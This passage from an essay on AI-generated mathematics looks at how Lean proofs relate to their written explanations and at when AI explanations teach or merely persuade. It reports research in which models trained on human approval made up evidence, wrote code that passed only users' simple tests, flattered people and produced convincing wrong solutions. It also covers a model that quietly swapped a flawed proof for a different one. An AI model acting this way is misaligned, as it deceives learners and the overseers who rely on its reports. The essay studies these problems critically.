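Next came Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same thing for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Tao called this paper "technically human-readable" and thought it needed more work. Its strategy was clear, though, because experts had expected it. A computer first finds an approximate solution that blows up, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. Similarly, because 1.41² = 1.9881 and 1.42² = 2.0164, some number between 1.41 and 1.42 must have a square of exactly 2. The Riemann proof came last, since it existed only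 in Lean.

An earlier result by Alpöge and Buckmaster shows how much human work can go into making a proof readable. In September they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) reported that the arguments had "significant AI input" and that the two had spent several weeks reworking them into an acceptable form. Buckmaster also explained some of the main ideas to him by phone. Tao could then describe the strategy, which other mathematicians had developed, in a few sentences. The strategy is to add small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow, let the larger motion amplify them until they dominate, and repeat with finer ripples.

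Two other results from 2026 were easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps whose formulas are polynomials, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas, is 1 everywhere, and its inverse, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), is also a polynomial map. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. A single map refutes this if its determinant is a non-zero constant and it sends two different points to the same place, and a computer can confirm both in moments.

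In July Tao wrote a post called *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about a map that someone had found with Anthropic's model Fable. He noted that the map was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The map settles the conjecture but doesn't show how anyone could have found it, so Tao wrote the post to explain that.

The other result was about pairs of points in the plane that are exactly one unit apart. For example, if four points form two equilateral triangles that share a side, and the sides are one unit long, then five of the six pairs are one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the number of such pairs can grow as one adds points, and an internal OpenAI model disproved it in May. People had to check an argument, because the conjecture concerns ever larger numbers of points and a single picture can't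 settle it. The Decoder, a news site, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the argument.

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Even so, a short, checkable object clearly speeds up verification, though someone still has to explain where it came from. Length clearly matters too, since nine people can read an ordinary proof but no one can read 17 million lines.

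Links to familiar theory seem to help only when there are few of them. Experts easily recognised the Navier–Stokes strategy because they had already considered it. The Riemann proof, however, has an enormous number of links to known theory. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone knows all of that well, so each reader has to learn a great deal before the new part makes sense.

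The two fluid results of November differ most in human effort. Both came with Lean proofs and at least partly readable papers, but the authors had finished writing only one of the papers. Tao also expected it to help that the Riemann proof had a human author whom others could ask. Alpöge can help only so much, though, because he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

### A correct theorem with an unchecked explanation

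*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that when an AI publishes both a readable paper and a Lean proof, the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. It separates two tasks that people often confuse: using a written proof as a starting point for any Lean proof of the same theorem, and translating the written proof faithfully, so that each definition, statement and argument in Lean matches the original. Lean can confirm that the AI has done the first but not the second, because it has no access to the written text.

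Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof and asked for a Lean version of it. The wrong proof factorises the polynomial as

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and adds that both factors are non-negative on the given range. At x = 0, this factorisation gives −1, although p(0) = 1. The second claim is wrong as well, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is

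p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

The first factor is a square and the second is non-negative whenever x ≥ −1, so the claim follows. ChatGPT's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it.

A student who had written the wrong proof would see that the "translation" had passed and might conclude that the reasoning was sound. Testing the theorem would not reveal the mistake, because the theorem is true. The mistake would appear only on a new question, such as where the curve touches the horizontal axis without crossing it. The wrong factorisation gives x = −1, but the right answer is x = 1. The student is like the apprentice who browns meat to seal in the juices, except that here a computer appears to have confirmed the false reason.

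The written proof can also be correct and still differ from the one Lean checked. For example, if A is a symmetric table of numbers (a matrix), the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. Bastounis and colleagues supplied a proof that changes to coordinates in which A has numbers only on its diagonal, then adds the squares of those numbers. ChatGPT's Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and added the squares of all the original entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the supplied proof gives 3² + (−1)² = 10, and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments are good lessons, but they teach different things, and Lean checked only the second.

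The same thing happened on a much larger scale with OpenAI's proof, announced on 8 September, that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI published a readable paper and described its Lean files as formalisations of the results in that paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. In one lemma, the paper recovers a function from its rate of change in a fixed direction, and limits how rough the recovered function can be:

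‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ C · ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁴

F is the given rate of change, and N⁻¹F is the function recovered from it. The Cᵐ size of a function is the largest value that it or any of its first m derivatives reaches. To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean statement needs m + 5.

Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies k, and the difference comes from how they add up these waves. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave at frequency k has size at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of the answer multiplies this by kᵐ, and recovering the function can multiply it by a further k, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions there are about k waves near each frequency, so the total behaves like 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + …, which is finite. With only three extra derivatives, it would behave like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.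 The Lean proof uses a fifth extra derivative and gets 1/k⁴, which shrinks faster than the sum needs.

This counting suggests that the paper's stronger lemma is also right. Bastounis and colleagues argue that nobody can cite the Lean files as evidence for the lemma. They do not say that it is wrong, and they make no claim about whether the written proof as a whole is correct. A mathematician who used the four-derivative version in later work would be wrong to believe that a computer had checked it. The paper and the Lean files also give different bounds on the effect of pressure, using different arguments, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

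Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder in general than the halting problem, because ordinary mathematical language is ambiguous. The halting problem is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop, and no program can do this in every case. Their result is about whether faithful translation is always possible, so we can infer little from it about how often translations go wrong. The examples are better evidence, though they don't give a rate either.

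The theorem is unaffected, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but the explanation people learn from has no such guarantee. Torres observes that the Riemann proof did not have this problem because it came with no written argument that could differ from the Lean code. The problem returns once someone writes a guide. Naskręcki's atlas makes comparison easier by linking each step to particular lines of Lean, and Rubinstein's guide lists what it has not proved, so readers can at least see where the explanation might differ from the checked proof.

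### From the first proof to the right proof

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes what mathematicians want from solving a problem as five stages. Someone finds a proof, and someone verifies it. An author then writes it up so that others can follow it. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the field's standard theory, where textbook authors give it its "right proof rather than its first proof" and connect it to related results.

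Until recently, a mathematician who completed the first stage had usually gained much of the understanding needed for the others. Mathematicians could therefore reward people for solving problems and expect explanations to follow. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages. Tao predicts that correct proofs will accumulate faster than people can write them up, referee them or work them into textbooks. He considers the last stage the most valuable and the least suited to AI.

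AI systems have a mixed record on the third stage. In a test called First Proof, four of them attempted ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and experts judged the results on correctness and exposition. For seven problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. But Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial points and rushes through, or even obscures, the new ones.

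In *This is normal bad work*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an account of what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She criticises OpenAI for releasing 372 results in 719 files without properly crediting the ideas in them, and with errors serious enough to warrant retraction. Learners also need such an account, because it shows them which parts of a proof deserve the most time.

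Better writing might not solve the problem, because Tao thinks a proof can also be too polished. When people write up something they found hard, they tend to leave traces of the difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These traces show readers where to slow down. Tao calls them "natural friction", as distinct from the artificial friction caused by typos and bad organisation. An AI can remove both kinds and present the hardest step in the same tone as the easiest, which leaves a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

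Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling with such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought out Bourgain's papers. This is weak evidence, because Tao is one of the most gifted mathematicians alive and there is no record of the readers who gave up. His claim would be easy to test. One group of students could study a polished proof and another the same proof with the difficult steps marked, and then each student could try a related problem alone.

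An AI could mark the difficult steps deliberately, but it would have to know which ones they were. The models that tried to rank exam questions by difficulty did this poorly. An AI could instead report where its own attempts had failed, as human authors do when they describe false starts. That would faithfully report what the AI found hard, but a reader may get stuck somewhere else. Tao also notes that current systems reveal little about how they reach their solutions, and companies treat the inner workings of their models as trade secrets.

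### Whether a proof nobody understands is enough

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that a result like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is an answer but not yet a solution. They distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. With AI, a proof can now be logical without being intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede hold that a genuine proof has to be both.

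They call the Lean formalisation of Navier–Stokes an important contribution because it secures certainty, and they acknowledge that an intelligible argument without certainty can do harm. When the geometer William Thurston announced a major theorem with incomplete proofs, critics complained that this could block progress because others could neither rely on the result nor get credit for finishing the proofs.

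In a later essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can go through it alone. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers on the Riemann proof, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for it either, but they learn only that the checkers accept it. De Toffoli and Duede recognise that mathematicians also rely on results from other fields that they have never checked. For those results, though, there is usually someone who understands the proof and can be asked about it.

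Whether to use the word "proof" for such a result is partly a matter of definition. The more important disagreement is about what an answer is worth without an explanation, and this varies from one theorem to another. The generalised Riemann hypothesis has immediate uses. For example, there is a quick test that can show a number is not prime, and if the hypothesis is true, any number n that passes it with every base up to 2(ln n)² must be prime. For a 100-digit number that means about 106,000 quick trials. This guarantee used to depend on an unproved hypothesis. It no longer does, and a programmer who relies on it gains nothing by understanding theta lifts. (There were already other ways to prove that a number is prime.)

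The Navier–Stokes answer has much less practical value. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out on Mastodon that engineers and weather forecasters already know what their fluid simulations can and can't do, and that a proof would not radically change their work. Mathematicians valued the problem mostly for the methods they hoped to develop while solving it. Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances, since people would have less reason to develop those methods once they knew the answer.

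Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, doubts that answers can be separated from understanding, even where answers are useful. He argues that people who lack understanding are likely to ask the wrong question, because they don't know which one would help them most. The prime test is an exception, but it fits his argument because mathematicians already understood the problem well enough to know exactly which fact they were missing.

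Cohn also thinks that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively, however good the teacher is. Learners have to question the ideas and rebuild them for themselves. He cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about sums of whole numbers. Even if it is correct, the proof has had little effect because the wider community has not been able to understand it. By contrast, Cohn was glad when Maryna Viazovska solved a problem he had tried to solve for years, because her solution opened up new work for him and others. If he is right about learning, people given a perfectly faithful explanation of the Riemann proof would still have to question and rebuild its ideas to understand it deeply.

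Mathematicians could also stop competing with AI and keep doing mathematics for its own sake, as chess players kept playing after computers beat them. De Toffoli and Duede partly agree, and mention the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's view that the point of playing a game is the process and not only winning. But they think this retreat is unnecessary, because mathematics was never only a contest to solve problems.

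Others are more hopeful about proofs that come before their explanations. McBurnett reports Alpöge's view that a very difficult proof is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If so, people could search a long machine-made proof for the definitions that would make it short. This agrees with Letovsky's conjecture about what makes a proof comprehensible. McBurnett also quotes two other mathematical writers, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, who imagine AI systems that distil large numbers of machine-found results into a form suited to people, with mathematicians as interpreters.

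### AI as a reading aid

AI has already helped people digest proofs, most clearly by finding mistakes. On the day Alpöge announced his result, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a readable 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used various AI models to find problems in the draft and had written to Vakil about them. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found that 293 of its statements were false as printed, and that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis it was meant to prove.

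AI can also compare an explanation with a checked proof. Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT they suspected a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes lemma and asked it to look. In under four minutes it found the difference between four and five derivatives, located it in the paper and in the Lean files, and traced it to the two ways of adding up waves. They had told it which lemma to look at, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problem unprompted. But the answer was easy to check, and a person would probably have needed much longer to find the right lines.

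The guides to the Riemann proof are a harder case, because only an expert can tell whether they are faithful. They don't take long to produce. Rubinstein had 265 pages within two days. McBurnett also reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. If mathematicians had done this after reading a guide, it would be good evidence that they understood the proof, since a transfer test measures whether people can apply an idea to a new case. But Axiom builds AI for mathematics, so the extension may show only that another machine could use the method.

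In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed a more direct way to use AI for understanding. In October he invited readers to explore a problem about the zeros of functions related to zeta, with AI helping people to understand the mathematics instead of doing it for them. Nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians who study a proof with AI can do more on their own afterwards. The tutoring trials tested this with students, but on material that teachers already understood. For the Riemann proof, one could ask mathematicians who had read an AI-written guide to explain the hard estimate at a blackboard, and to say which of its steps would fail if one of the assumptions were weaker. Lean could check their answers once someone had translated them faithfully.

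## How teaching turns into persuasion

Most subjects have no checker like Lean, so developers often ask people whether a model's answers seem right and train it on their judgments. But a wrong answer can seem right, so this training may make the model more convincing without making it more accurate.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and a person accepts or rejects each answer. When the AI writes candidly, showing its working and admitting its doubts, the person accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. When it writes persuasively, hiding the weak points and sounding sure, the person accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

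| Out of 100 answers | Candid style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 56 | 66.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 6 | 21 |
| All answers accepted | 62 | 87.5 |
| Correct judgements (right accepted, wrong rejected) | 80 | 75.5 |

A reward for approval depends only on the third row, where the persuasive style scores 25.5 points higher. But with that style, the person accepts more than three times as many wrong answers and judges less well overall. Training can favor persuasion without anyone intending it, because it makes approved answers more likely and people approve persuasive answers more often.

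If p is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers the person accepts, and b the share of wrong ones, then

approval = p·a + (1 − p)·b

correct judgements = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

Raising a improves both. Raising b, so that more wrong answers get through, improves approval and damages judgement by the same amount.

With these acceptance rates, the persuasive style lowers the share of correct judgements only if the AI is right less than about 77% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the persuasive style would raise that share from 80% to 88.5%, but the person would get there by accepting almost everything. A lesson should increase the difference a − b, which shows how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The persuasive style reduces it from 60 points to 25, however accurate the AI is.

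### Training on human feedback

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in real training. The study used the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings and the main model then learns to produce output that the reward model scores highly. It trained two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. 35 readers and 10 programming students judged the output before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

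| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong output accepted before | Wrong output accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgements of arguments for answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. The reading model had made up evidence before the training too, but some of it had been nonsensical or irrelevant. After the training, its made-up evidence was more coherent and relevant. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing.

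The programming reward imitated how the students checked programs, which a pilot study had found was typically with two or three simple tests. The trained model learned to pass such tests. In one example, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the student's first test. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. They spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes.

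Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers instead of human approval. Those models did improve at the tasks, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the misleading behaviour, rather than reinforcement learning in general. A detector that could almost perfectly recognise a model deliberately built to write flawed code did little better than chance on the approval-trained models, which is consistent with the idea that they were not doing anything like deliberate lying.

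The models were small and the judges were in a hurry, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which researchers trained a frontier-scale model in 80 environments they chose because they knew it could exploit them. They flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes. Because they chose flawed environments, this isn't a normal rate. It also measures the model's reasoning, not whether people believed the result. Still, the experiment suggests that larger models have the problem too.

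### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, rewarded models directly for changing people's minds. It had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

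One method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose among them. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points with this method, up from about 6, which was about as much as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

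Personalization and computing power mattered less than many people had feared. Giving the model information about the participant raised persuasiveness by less than half a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. In the version published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%.

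The most persuasive prompt told the model to offer facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "be as persuasive as you can". Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than either. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. A later comparison with skilled human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found a similar pattern. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited how much it could write, and people who made more claims were also more persuasive.

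This is good for teaching only if the facts are true. Overall, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed only the later stages of training between the two versions, in ways that outsiders can't examine, so training on approval may or may not have caused these differences.

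False claims did not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Models may persuade by the quantity of their evidence, and keep making claims after they run out of good evidence. With the fact-based prompt, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. In a nine-minute conversation, that leaves a listener about 20 seconds to think about each claim, so an invented figure can persuade as well as a real one.

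### Whether the truth has an advantage

The essay that called logical argument an "asymmetric weapon" assumed that listeners can tell a good argument from a bad one. Several experiments have since tested that assumption by having the same AI argue both sides.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows how much participants' belief changed on a scale of 0 to 100, and what share of the AI's main factual claims were clearly false.

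| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Clearly false claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about equally good at misleading people and at correcting them. Participants even rated the misleading AI higher for the quality of its arguments and for telling them something new. The truth did have one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell below its starting level.

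The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds and left the correcting effect almost unchanged. The rest of the misleading effect remained even with few clearly false claims. The electrician's apprentice similarly drew a false conclusion from a true example. Costello and colleagues also found that a newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory, but a refusal protects people only when someone openly asks for deception.

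In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, argued for a right or a wrong answer. The human partners earned a bonus if they persuaded the quiz taker.

| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
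|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 points |

Claude persuaded people to accept more right and wrong answers than the human persuaders did, but its advantage was three times as large for wrong answers. If both were right 70% of the time, people would accept 75.7% of Claude's answers and 70.2% of the humans', but would judge Claude's slightly less accurately, at 78.3% against 79.0% (calculated here, not in the paper). Claude wrote about five times as much and used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often, which seemed to account for part of its advantage. Claude also became less persuasive over the ten questions, mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers.

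People seem better able to tell when an AI is wrong if they already know something about the subject. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss science and logic puzzles with GPT-4.5. In the first conversation, about a puzzle they had felt sure of, the AI persuaded students who disagreed with it 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the puzzles they had felt least sure of, being right gave the AI no advantage. This is a bad sign for teaching knowledge that only a machine has, because the learner would know little that could help her spot a false claim.

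An older experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), had 1,192 people rate headlines and trivia statements before and after hearing from an AI. Deceptive explanations, written by GPT-3, changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than a bare verdict of "true" or "false". But the paper mislabels one of its own examples. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and classes as deceptive the correct explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it. If other items had the same fault, some "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were correct.

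### Wrong reasons for right answers

In those experiments the AI's conclusion was sometimes false. A teacher can also lead a pupil to the right answer for the wrong reason, as the cook did with browned meat. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Some participants had no help. The others saw correct labels from GPT-4o, and some of them also read explanations, which were sometimes wrong. The wrong explanations attributed features visible in the picture to a different style.

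Participants classified 12 buildings with their assigned help and then six more without any. Finally, they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Help | Correct during the task | Correct alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
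| Label and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's summary that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. People who had read wrong explanations scored 9 points lower on the unaided test than those who had read correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They still scored 12 points higher than people who had received no help. The harm to their descriptions of the styles was clearer, as these were significantly worse than those by people who had seen only the labels, although the differences from the other two groups could also be due to chance.

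So people probably learned to recognise the buildings from the correct labels and picked up some false reasons along the way. A transfer test might reveal more of the damage, for example by asking which features an architect should keep when extending a Georgian house. The experiment may also understate the harm, because participants could open a correct description of each style whenever they liked. On the other hand, the session took about 15 minutes, and nobody checked whether participants still remembered the false reasons a week later.

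### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists have found that people are poor at noticing when an explanation makes no sense, even when it is about everyday objects. Most of us think we know how a zip works until someone asks us to explain it step by step, and then we rate our understanding lower. This is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Following an explanation is much easier than producing one, but it can leave the same feeling of having understood.

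Conversation with an AI can greatly strengthen that feeling. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence in their answers to the last puzzle rose from 21% to 76% after a conversation that typically lasted little more than a minute. Their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The AI argued against each student's first answer, so it was right about half the time, and the students had no way to tell when it was right.

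People can also learn without feeling that they have, as in Contractor and Reyes's trial. Learners' impressions are therefore a poor guide in both directions, and judging teaching by asking people whether a lesson helped would reward the lessons that feel best.

Seeing more of the AI's reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave 752 people relevant information that the AI lacked, in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. When the AI showed its reasoning, whatever the length, people trusted it more and made less use of the information only they had. In the Karlsruhe experiment, people who read wrong explanations trusted the AI about as much as those who read correct ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes that in earlier research, explanations could help people understand an AI's advice without clearly improving their decisions.

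Finding out the right answer did help. Jones and colleagues varied whether students learned the solution after each conversation. The assistant was right four times in a row for some students and wrong four times in a row for others. The researchers then counted how often each assistant persuaded the student on a fifth puzzle.

| After four conversations | Students learned the solutions | Students did not |
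|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right | 95% | 90% |
| Assistant always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students didn't have the solutions, four bad lessons in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. Students trusted the assistant from the beginning and became more careful only when they saw it fail. Even then, they couldn't tell whether it had made mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

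These students were unsure about the fifth puzzle. In a later experiment, the AI argued against a correct answer that the student was almost certain of. After giving four wrong answers, it persuaded the student 48% of the time if the student had not seen the solutions, and still did so 21% of the time if they had. A chess player can get this kind of feedback by playing on from a position, but someone learning history or politics may never get it.

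### What still separates teaching from persuasion

One might object that the distinction between teaching and persuasion is artificial. Facts persuade people, as the political experiments show, and someone who changes her mind because of good evidence has learned something. Teachers also persuade to teach. A pupil who thinks she is bad at maths won't practise until somebody persuades her otherwise. The guide GPT-4o wrote for novice tutors helped mostly by making their replies more caring.

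Teaching and persuasion overlap, but researchers can measure two differences between them. One is how much a method's success depends on the truth. With no limits on its arguments, GPT-4o moved belief in conspiracy theories by 12 or 13 points in either direction, which is persuasion in the narrow sense. When instructed to be accurate, it moved people 11 points towards disbelief but under 5 towards belief. The subject and the model were the same, so the change came from restricting which arguments the AI could use.

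Teaching also differs from persuasion in what people can do afterwards. A person who has learned how a tax works should be able to predict who would pay more if the threshold changed, and would get this wrong if the lesson had been false. In the political experiments, people reported their opinions, but nobody asked them to work out the effects of a policy that the chatbot hadn't mentioned. How long the effect lasts isn't enough to distinguish teaching from persuasion, because persuasion can last too. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

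Motivation fits this account if we separate the decision to study from the content of the lesson. A speech that convinces a pupil to spend an hour on fractions might work just as well if fractions were useless, so it is persuasion. It doesn't harm what she learns as long as she accepts each result because she has worked it out. It becomes harmful when it makes her accept the answers as well. Of the strategies Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most strongly linked to people changing their answers. Telling a struggling pupil "You're clearly good at this" can keep her working for another ten minutes, or it can lead her to accept a wrong answer. A reward for approval favours both uses, while a reward based on what she can do alone afterwards would favour only the first.

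## Training a model to teach

Instead of rewarding a model when people like its lessons, developers could reward it for what learners can do alone afterwards. In its simplest form the reward is

reward = s_after − s_before − λ·L

Here s_before and s_after are the shares of test problems that the learner solves unaided before and after the lesson. L measures how far the tutor gave the answers away, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and λ is the weight on L. Subtracting s_before means the tutor gets no credit for what the learner already knew.

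Suppose a pupil can solve 40% of some problems on percentages. One tutor does her homework, and she is delighted but scores only 45% afterwards. Another makes her find each mistake herself, and she scores 60% but is tired of percentages. With λ = 0.1, the first tutor gets a reward of 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 and the second gets 0.20. A reward based on the pupil's approval could easily rank the first tutor higher.

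The scores are hard to collect. Training takes thousands of lessons with a test after each one, so researchers usually have another language model play the learner.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

An older method rewards a model for writing solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong "prover" to solve grade-school maths problems and a weak "verifier" to judge its solutions. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round of the game had three steps:

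1. The verifier studied right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, and learned to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training material, so that the same trick would not work in the next round.

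In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and got 75. It did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

The sneaky role makes the verifier harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is close to rewarding it for approval. With all but the most robust verifiers, the prover eventually found wrong solutions that scored well, and the researchers ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

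To test whether the game helped people, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gave readers 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually largely unintelligible, and readers made nearly twice as many errors on them as on the original model's solutions. When the helpful prover was trained with the game instead, readers judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's. But the game improved the prover's own accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone did.

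The method also seemed to need a moderate gap between prover and verifier. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, while the sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures.

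*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites its solutions for the verifier. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the older method. They acknowledge that the older method may have done so badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

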